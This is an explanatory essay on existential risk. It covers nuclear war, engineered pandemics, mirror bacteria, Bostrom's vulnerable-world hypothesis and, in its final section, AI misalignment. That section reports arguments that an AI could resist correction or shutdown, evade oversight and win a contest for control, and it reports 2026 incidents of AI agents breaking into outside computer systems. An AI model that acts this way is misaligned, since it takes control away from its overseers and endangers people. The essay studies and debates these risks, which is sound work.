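# Existential Risk from Advanced Technology and the Role of Luck in Past Safety

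## What an existential risk is, and what it means to give one a probability

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or that some event will permanently destroy most of what humanity could have become. Novelists wrote about human extinction in the nineteenth century, and scientists began studying it seriously after 1945, when nuclear weapons gave people a means of causing it. Engineered organisms and artificial intelligence have since become possible causes too.

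Nothing has ended humanity so far, and anyone who estimates existential risk has to decide how much that fact shows about the size of the risk. We would expect this record if the danger were small, but it could also result from good management of a large danger, or from luck. Luck here means a good outcome that small changes outside anyone's control would have turned into a bad one. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) credit both luck and the scientists, campaigners and officials who worked to reduce the danger.

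### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its modern form. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). At the personal scale, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local scale, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, and threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

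Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the wording to require that extinction be premature and to specify that the potential at stake was for "desirable future development". Extinction has to be premature because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the physics of the universe will end humanity eventually, and that should not count as a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Both versions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life because it would be no disaster if a flourishing species descended from humans replaced *Homo sapiens*. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

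Extinction is the clearest case under all these definitions, but an existential catastrophe can also leave people alive. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic whose few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world forever. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons, and Ord likewise doesn't count new dark ages as existential catastrophes, though they would be terrible.

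In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a catastrophe is existential. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most readers to see a larger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much larger one between the two wars, because only the second eliminates all later history. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would leave 80 million. It would be a global catastrophe if their descendants rebuilt and an existential one if they never did, even though the death toll would be the same. An estimate of existential risk from nuclear war therefore has to include a guess about whether survivors would rebuild over the following centuries, and there is even less evidence about that than about the war itself.

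The requirement that the loss be permanent causes a further difficulty. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a world dictatorship that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since the loss may turn out to be temporary. They propose to call an event an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If escape has a 5% probability and would restore everything, while failure leaves a future worth nothing, then expected value falls by 95% when the regime takes power. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe even if rebels win a century later. For everyday use, they recommend saying "extinction risk" when the speaker means extinction.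 This is good advice, since people often conflate extinction risk with existential risk, as Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Era of Global Risk*.

Confusing global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction can greatly change a reported probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity this century. Of those 20 percentage points, 19 are for disasters from which the world recovers and 1 is for disasters from which it does not, including 0.2 for extinction. The forecaster also gives 1% to a permanent dictatorship that kills rather few people. The forecaster's probabilities are then 19% for a global catastrophe from which the world recovers, 2% for existential catastrophe and 0.2% for extinction. If three newspapers each reported a different one of these figures as the "risk of doom", readers could think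 that forecasters disagreed by a factor of almost 100, although all three figures came from the same person.

*Democratising Risk* objects to the broad definitions themselves, arguing that abstract and ambiguous definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can then distort the results. Bostrom's classification, for example, counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but its technology permanently levels off somewhat above today's level and far below what is possible. Someone who would be content with that future would not count it. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast about the world and still report different existential risks. They would at least agree on whether a given future involved extinction.

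### Natural and human-made risks

The probability of some natural hazards can be estimated from how often they have happened. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, which means roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of at least one such impact in a century. The chance of extinction is lower still, because an impact that killed everyone would probably require a larger body, 3 to 10 km across. Humanity has also survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom considers it unlikely on the face of it that any of them will end the species in the next hundred.

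Neither kind of reassurance applies to the hazards that people create. Nuclear arsenals are less than a century old, and some of the technologies that worry Bostrom most do not exist yet. A species can survive for a long time without ever facing a particular weapon. Natural and human-made hazards also overlap. A new disease may arise naturally in an animal, but air travel, the food trade and large cities affect how far it spreads, so even a natural hazard may not occur at the rate it did in the distant past.

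### Credence, chance and frequency

Philosophers distinguish several meanings of "probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of systems, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. A person's degree of confidence is called a credence. The physical kind of probability is called a chance, and it does not depend on what anyone believes. An observed frequency differs from both, because it is a count of how often an event happened out of the occasions on which it could have.

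A die can illustrate the difference between chance, credence and frequency. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. If the die is fair, the chance of rolling a star has a definite value between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. An observer who supposes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will have a credence of 1/3. Six hundred rolls would produce a frequency close to the chance, and the observer could then correct the credence. Nobody can correct a credence about existential catastrophe this way, because the frequency of such catastrophes in human history is zero and would have been zero for every observer before the first one.

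The first test of an atomic bomb shows the difference between credence and chance. Some of the scientists involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so the chance was always zero. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some probability of disaster given what was known at the time, and people have to act on the knowledge they have. His later paper compares the situation to a dark cave that might contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell. For Bostrom, the probability of an existential risk is roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, so a new calculation can change it even if nothing else in the world has changed.

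It is less obvious that human affairs have chances at all. Greaves notes that if the most basic physics is deterministic, the chance of whatever actually happens is always 1. But she points out that people sensibly speak of a coin's chance of landing heads without settling that question, and that a good theory of political behavior might likewise assign a chance to war. Her example is President Kennedy's remark that the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The remark expressed Kennedy's credence, which could have been higher or lower than the actual chance of war.

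Lohn doubts that a single probability is useful for catastrophic risks from AI, where uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. He proposes that experts report two quantities, the strength of the evidence for an outcome (1/6 for the star) and what remains possible after subtracting the evidence against it (4/6). One expert may have evidence worth 25% for catastrophe and 75% against. Another may have 0.1% for, 0.3% against, and no information about the rest. Both can arrive at a probability of 25%, though new evidence should move the second expert far more easily. This is a good reason to ask for more than one number, but a weaker reason to give up on credences, because a government deciding how much to spend on prevention has to give the disaster some weight, whether or not it states that weight.

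### The event, the period and the accumulated risk

A probability of catastrophe is meaningless unless it specifies an event and a deadline. The probability that humanity will eventually go extinct is 100%. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no deadline. A 25% risk corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.29% if the period is a century, or about 0.03% if it is a thousand years.

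It is just as easy to lose track of which event a probability refers to. Lohn cites a 25% estimate from a group of forecasters who were concerned about AI, and describes it in one place as the probability of existential catastrophe and in another as the probability of extinction by 2100. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* makes clear that Ord's estimate of one in six is for existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. But in Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord describes it as the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years", which sounds like extinction.

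Once the event is fixed, a short formula converts between periods. Let *p* be the annual risk, the probability that the event happens within one year. The probability of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. If the risk is the same every year, the probability of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the accumulated risk is whatever remains:

accumulated risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

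If the risk is 0.2% a year, the probability of surviving a century is 0.998^100, or about 0.82, so the accumulated risk is about 18%. Multiplying the annual risk by 100 gives 20%, which is close. At 2% a year, however, multiplying gives an impossible 200%, while compounding gives 87%.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
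| 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

The formula can also convert a risk per century into an annual risk. A one-in-six risk per century means that the probability of survival is 5/6. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, so the annual risk is about 0.18%. Beard and Bronson mention a 2013 study that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%. Spread evenly over 66 years, that is about 1.4% a year. This is far above 0.18%, but the two figures are compatible because the 0.18% covers only existential catastrophes, and a nuclear war might not be one. Bostrom, for example, does not think that a war between India and Pakistan would threaten humanity's long-term potential.

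Risk often varies from year to year. It can be concentrated in crises. If 1962 alone carried a one in three chance of nuclear war, the other 65 years would need only about 0.8% each to reach the same 61%, and an average over the whole period would understate the danger of a crisis and overstate that of a quiet year. Risk can also rise or fall over time. Ord thinks that it is rising as humanity's power outgrows its wisdom. Suppose the annual risk is 0.05% for fifty years and 0.35% for the next fifty. The total for the century is still about 18%, but only 2.5% falls in the first half, against 9.5% under a constant rate. When the rate varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the survival probabilities for each year.

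A subtler error is to average the possible annual risks before compounding them. A person might be 90% sure that a technology is harmless and 10% sure that it carries an annual risk of 2%. The average annual risk is 0.2%, which compounds to 18% over a century. The right answer is just under 9%, because a 2% annual risk compounds to 87% over a century and there is a 10% chance that this risk exists. Averaging first treats the annual risk as if it were drawn again each year, when the same unknown rate applies in all hundred years.

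Researchers can estimate the annual risk from the record of survival, close calls, models of accident chains and expert judgment. Close calls are incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not. An accident chain is a sequence of steps, each with its own probability, that leads from a first event to a catastrophe. The survival record and close calls come from past events, while models and expert judgment can also extend to technologies that nobody has built yet.

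## How weapons, engineered organisms and future inventions could end humanity

A technology can kill enormous numbers of people without threatening the survival of the species. Anyone who argues that it could cause an existential catastrophe has to identify the hazard and explain how the harm would reach the whole world, why defenses would fail to stop it, and why any survivors would never recover. Most weapons could not cause worldwide harm because they destroy only what is near them. Whether survivors could recover is the easiest question to overlook, although it distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a global one.

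### Nuclear war

Nuclear explosions kill by blast, heat and radiation, mostly in and around their targets. For people far away, the greatest danger would probably come from smoke. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen helped discover this in the early 1980s, when a Swedish journal asked scientists to think about the environmental effects of a nuclear war. In the Nobel Prize's interview *Paul J. Crutzen* (2000), he recalled that he had not wanted to take part at first, because he assumed that such a war would kill everyone several times over anyway. He then realized that bombs alone could make "an awful world" but could not wipe out humanity, because people live all over the world. Once he considered the smoke, he came to think that humanity, or a large part of it, might be at risk after all.

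The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, traces the sequence from explosions to famine. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometers away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the wreckage. Where there is enough to burn, these fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air lifts soot high into the atmosphere. Rain and other processes soon clear soot from the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years and spread around the world, blocking sunlight. The land cools quickly, rainfall patterns change within about two weeks, and the loss of ozone lets through more ultraviolet radiation. The oceans respond more slowly and may stay colder for decades after the soot has gone. Harvests shrink or fail, and people go hungry even in countries that took no part in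 the war.

The first climate models of this process predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions but still found catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers. From 2007, researchers also modeled smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, and accounted for cuts to the US and Russian arsenals. They found that a US–Russian war could still cool the planet to the temperatures of the coldest part of the last ice age, 18,000 years ago.

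The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries in 2022. Assuming that international food trade stopped, they estimated that a limited war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would leave about 255 million people without food two years later. A US–Russian war that put 150 million tonnes there would leave more than 5 billion without food.

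These estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a large quantity there would cause substantial cooling, but they disagree about whether a war would produce it. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and concluded that significant global cooling was unlikely because too little soot rose high enough. Robock and others replied that the team had modeled an area with too little to burn. Ross sees a pattern since the 1980s of university scientists warning of severe cooling and weapons scientists stressing the uncertainties. He attributes it partly to the interests of the weapons laboratories, though he grants that neither side is politically neutral. Those interests may explain why the two groups emphasize different things, but they aren't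 evidence about how much of a modern city would burn.

The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models, gave no death toll and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its assignment. It proposed more realistic wars for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 or one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has. Some also assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the committee thought about half was more likely. It found relatively large uncertainty at the start of the sequence, in the fires and their smoke, and at the end, where the outcome depends on how people behave. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, and past city fires may be a poor guide.

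These findings are a good reason to distrust any precise death toll, high or low. At the report's launch, its authors advised researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for most purposes, but an estimate of extinction risk depends almost entirely on the extreme cases, so someone has to study them too. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

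Most analysts nevertheless separate mass death from extinction. Even if the estimate of 5 billion deaths is right, more than a billion people would survive. Cooling would be uneven, and in the famine models Australia and New Zealand do much better than the northern countries that would do most of the fighting. The soot would clear over about a decade, and the survivors would have far fewer people to feed. Such a war would be an existential catastrophe only if the cooling were much worse than the models predict or the survivors never rebuilt an advanced civilization. Neither is impossible. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000.

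### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

A contagious disease can reach the whole world from a single starting point, which no bomb can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary weapons, a small nuclear bomb and a germ that can kill billions after a single release. Five semi-skilled people could make either one in a year. The bomb would make terrorism much worse, but most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that if the germ were possible, somebody would destroy civilization within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

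Defenses against disease work better with more time, because health agencies have to notice an outbreak and companies have to develop vaccines and make billions of doses. A natural disease may stop spreading if it kills its hosts too fast, but one designed to do harm might not have this weakness.

The hardest part of the argument is again explaining why no one would survive. Some people live on remote islands or are at sea, some would isolate themselves, and some would probably be resistant. As the population fell, the remaining people would meet less often and the disease would spread more slowly. Killing everyone would therefore take something far worse than any known pandemic, and very few groups have ever wanted to do it. Even so, Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, some thirty times his figure for nuclear war, because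 biotechnology is advancing quickly and becoming available to more people. The difference between the two figures reflects a judgment about future technology that the record of past pandemics cannot confirm.

Mirror life might overcome the limits that protect survivors from an ordinary disease. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. Some of them had previously worked toward that goal.

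Living things recognize one another largely by the shapes of molecules, so the scientists feared that immune systems might not detect a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not either. It could then spread through soil and water as well as from host to host. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Isolation would give little protection against an organism that lived in the environment and killed crops. If the biology works as they fear, extinction is more plausible than it would be in an ordinary pandemic.

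The warning led to further meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June. There are several reasons to doubt the danger. A mirror bacterium could not digest many of the sugars and proteins in nature, so it might grow too slowly to matter. The scientists had already answered that some nutrients have no handedness and that ordinary bacteria can live on them. Immune systems might also recognize more of a mirror organism than expected. Researchers can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules, which are not alive, but a decisive experiment would require the organism itself. In 2024 the scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. That leaves time for research, but some chemists worry that restrictions imposed this early could obstruct work on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

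### The urn of inventions

Scientists noticed the danger of mirror life well before anyone could create it, but Bostrom considers inventions whose dangers might appear too late. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than care or wisdom.

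The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly its condition today. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

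Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of today's eight billion people) or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Many disasters of that size would be global catastrophes but not existential ones, so a person can accept the hypothesis without accepting any particular existential risk. Bostrom mentions a stricter version that covers only existential catastrophes. He treats even the main version as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

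He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology that carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment sets off a process that destroys the Earth |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups can cause it | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A country can escape retaliation by striking first |
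| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |

The danger in a Type 0 case comes from miscalculation. Bostrom considers the physics example extremely unlikely, but he recalls that in 1954 a US hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 scientists had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

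By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could expect to strike back after an attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. In Bostrom's example of Type 2a, submarines are easy to track, so each side has reason to attack first, even if neither wants a war. He thinks biological weapons, drone swarms or artificial intelligence could produce similar incentives in the future.

### Easy nuclear weapons and bromine

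In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the thought experiment behind Type 1, Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

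Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret further. A government ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder why it was imposed, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries, but only after several cities had been destroyed, and they would miss some. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant police raids and executions for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever civilization recovers.

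The argument depends more on the number of potential attackers than on any one of them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an attack and that no threat of punishment would deter them. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If only one in twenty of them succeeded, they would destroy 400 cities.

Crutzen gave an example from history. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, first in refrigerators and later in spray cans. In the stratosphere these gases release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Crutzen said that bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone, atom for atom, while Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) repeats a figure of 45. At either figure, using bromine might have spread the ozone hole across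 the world by the 1970s, before scientists understood its cause. In his lecture *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, Crutzen called mankind "very lucky".

Even the ozone hole caused by chlorine came as a surprise. *The Ozone Hole* (Crutzen, 2004) lists five conditions that had to occur together, including temperatures below about −80 °C and the return of sunlight after the polar night. The rate of ozone loss also rises with the square of the concentration of a reactive form of chlorine. The stratosphere held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so ozone loss was about 36 times as fast. British scientists discovered the hole in 1985 because they had been taking careful measurements over Antarctica for years. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026), instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage as early as the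 late 1950s. Nobody had such instruments then, so a disaster caused by bromine could have been well under way before anyone knew to look for it.

The bromine case is weaker evidence for a black ball than it first appears. Chlorine is far more abundant than bromine and cheaper, so manufacturers had a reason to prefer it regardless of its effect on ozone, and luck may have played little part in the choice. A worldwide ozone hole would have damaged crops and harmed people and animals, but the damage would have slowly begun to heal once production stopped, so it would more likely have been a global catastrophe than an existential one.

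The choice of chlorine was also a different kind of luck from the difficulty of making nuclear weapons. The companies could have chosen otherwise, but the difficulty comes from the physics of fission, which no one could have changed. Easy nuclear weapons were always impossible, though nobody could have known this in 1933. The ignition of the atmosphere, which some scientists feared before the first atomic test, was also always impossible.

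### Does invention resemble drawing from an urn?

The urn metaphor implies that inventors can't predict a ball's color at all before they draw it, which Bostrom admits is unrealistic. He proposes adding textures that hint at a ball's color, elastic bands that tie some balls together, and a crowd of people who all reach in at once. If inventors can feel the texture, they can leave a suspicious ball alone, as the scientists who warned about mirror life want everyone to do. The crowd makes this difficult because every laboratory that can reach the ball has to leave it alone too.

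Another weakness of the urn hypothesis is that it gives no timescale. Bostrom says that if there is a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. Suppose they draw one ball at random each year. If one ball in 1,000 is black, the probability of drawing a black one within a century is about 10%. If one in 100,000 is black, the probability is about 0.1%. The hypothesis is true in both cases, but a government would respond very differently.

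It would help to know what happened to other civilizations that drew from the same urn. Nielsen (2023) opens a set of notes on the hypothesis with a 1978 passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about people who see no sign of extraterrestrials and infer that advanced civilizations destroy themselves. Sagan thought this despair premature. We would see the same empty sky if humans were among the first advanced civilizations.

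The color of a ball can also change as people invent defenses. Bostrom says that a vulnerability can open when a dangerous technology appears and close when a protective one arrives. He recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

The recovery of the ozone layer shows that a defense can arrive in time. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to control the chemicals responsible. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, used a model of the atmosphere to estimate that by 2013 the treaty had already prevented much larger losses, including a deep ozone hole over the Arctic. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the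 Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then set on course for recovery.

The success in phasing out CFCs may not carry over to weapons, because industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals and no country gained a military advantage by keeping them. Bostrom prefers the example of nuclear disarmament, where decades of effort brought only limited results even though everyone acknowledged the danger. He also argues that some destructive technologies may never have an adequate defense, and that the warning could be very short. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next. Defenses do improve, but they won't necessarily improve faster than the threats.

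### The case for surveillance, and its critics

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing human motives, greatly strengthening policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two would help only a little. Halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, for example, would reduce the danger by much less than half. Suppose a million such people exist, and a new weapon might need anywhere from one to a million willing users to devastate civilization, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting their number to 500,000 prevents devastation only if the weapon needs more than 500,000 users, which has about a 5% chance of being true.

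This leads Bostrom to consider a form of policing he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software watches for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says that protection against a wide range of black balls counts in favor of such powers, and counts more the more probable the hypothesis is, but he leaves open whether governments should build the system.

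Critics have sometimes missed these qualifications. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions. This slightly overstates how limited Bostrom's claim is. His summary says that a general ability to deal with inventions of this kind would require real-time worldwide surveillance, and that in some scenarios it would have to be in place before the invention appeared.

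The most serious objection is that the remedy could cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might remain under its control permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from new weapons this century from 2% to 0.5%, but would add a 2% risk of permanent dictatorship. Total existential risk would rise from 2% to about 2.5%. Repression could also radicalize more people into wanting to destroy everything. Surveillance at home also does little about wars between states, and Bostrom thinks it could make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens.

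Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific threat to appear, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and the threat might leave only days to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. But a future government could switch it on for its own purposes, so its proponents have to estimate the risk of dictatorship as well as the risk from new weapons. Narrower measures avoid much of this problem. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, and a small number of closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine for it. These measures would not stop every technology that could destroy civilization, but they address a danger that people can already identify, and they restrict everyone's freedom much less.

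## How artificial intelligence could end humanity, and the objections

Nuclear weapons and engineered germs are dangerous because of what people might do with them. People could misuse artificial intelligence too, but many researchers worry more about misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. People might also lose their influence gradually, without any attack, as they hand over more of the economy and government to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a catastrophe would not require an AI to be conscious or hostile, and that badly run organizations and competition between developers could contribute to one.

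### The argument from misalignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at essentially every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has five premises:

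1. AI systems will become much more capable than people.
2. These systems will pursue goals persistently.
3. Training does not reliably determine which goals they pursue.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and resist correction.
5. Humans would lose a contest with such a system.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. MIRI's leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. To justify that figure by this argument alone, they would have to be about 98% sure of each premise on average, given that the earlier ones are true. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of a similar argument and arrived at a much lower overall probability.

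### Whether AI will surpass human ability

MIRI's *The Problem*, an online statement of the same position, argues that AI can exceed human intelligence. The width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, but a company can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many processors. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games. AI systems might also help design better AI systems, which would speed up progress further.

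Go is a favorable example because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify, as in Go, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Winning a struggle for control of the world would also be an open-ended task.

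Even so, these three researchers, well-known critics of superintelligence predictions, expect AI to keep improving quickly. The older objection that progress has slowed is therefore no longer convincing. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* said language models showed no sign of the rapid progress of 2022 and 2023. By the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

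Leaders of the main Western AI companies have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In it, they also ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Companies gain from seeming close to a breakthrough, but this would be an odd request to make for publicity.

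The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment published in February 2026, judged that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control (cited in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. That judgment came before the incidents of mid-2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

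Recent progress mainly supports the first premise. It also gives the second some support, because companies now use AI agents that carry out long tasks with little help. It is much weaker evidence about who would win a conflict or which goals training produces, since a system that can prove a difficult theorem may be perfectly obedient.

### Whether an AI wants anything

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to doubt the second premise. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument was that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill everyone, and that it was not clear that an AI had any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls his old objections "layer-1" arguments, meaning those that occur to people when they first think about a subject and that already have well-known replies.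 Anyone who still holds such a view has to answer those replies. Gowers says he still does not know how worried to be.

The usual reply is that the argument does not depend on the AI having feelings. MIRI calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish presumably feels nothing, but it finds a new plan whenever an opponent blocks the old one. Companies have good commercial reasons to build AIs that can complete long projects in the real world, and these AIs need a similar persistence because such projects are full of surprises.

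The philosopher Maarten Boudry still defends a version of the objection. In his essay *What Does AI Want?*, he answers "nothing much". Animals struggle to survive because evolution favored those that did, and no AI has that history. But an AI without a survival instinct could still resist being switched off, because it cannot finish a task once it is off.

Stockfish also shows the limits of this reply. It has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it evaluates only moves on the board. An AI would be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe only if its goals concerned the outside world and it could plan ways to keep people from interfering. A chess program doesn't meet these conditions, but an AI that ran a company for years might well. The second premise therefore depends less on whether AI has wants than on what work people give it.

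### Why developers may not get the goals they choose

Developers choose a learning algorithm, which adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI system until its outputs score well, instead of writing the system's goals line by line. The resulting system works, but nobody fully understands how. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

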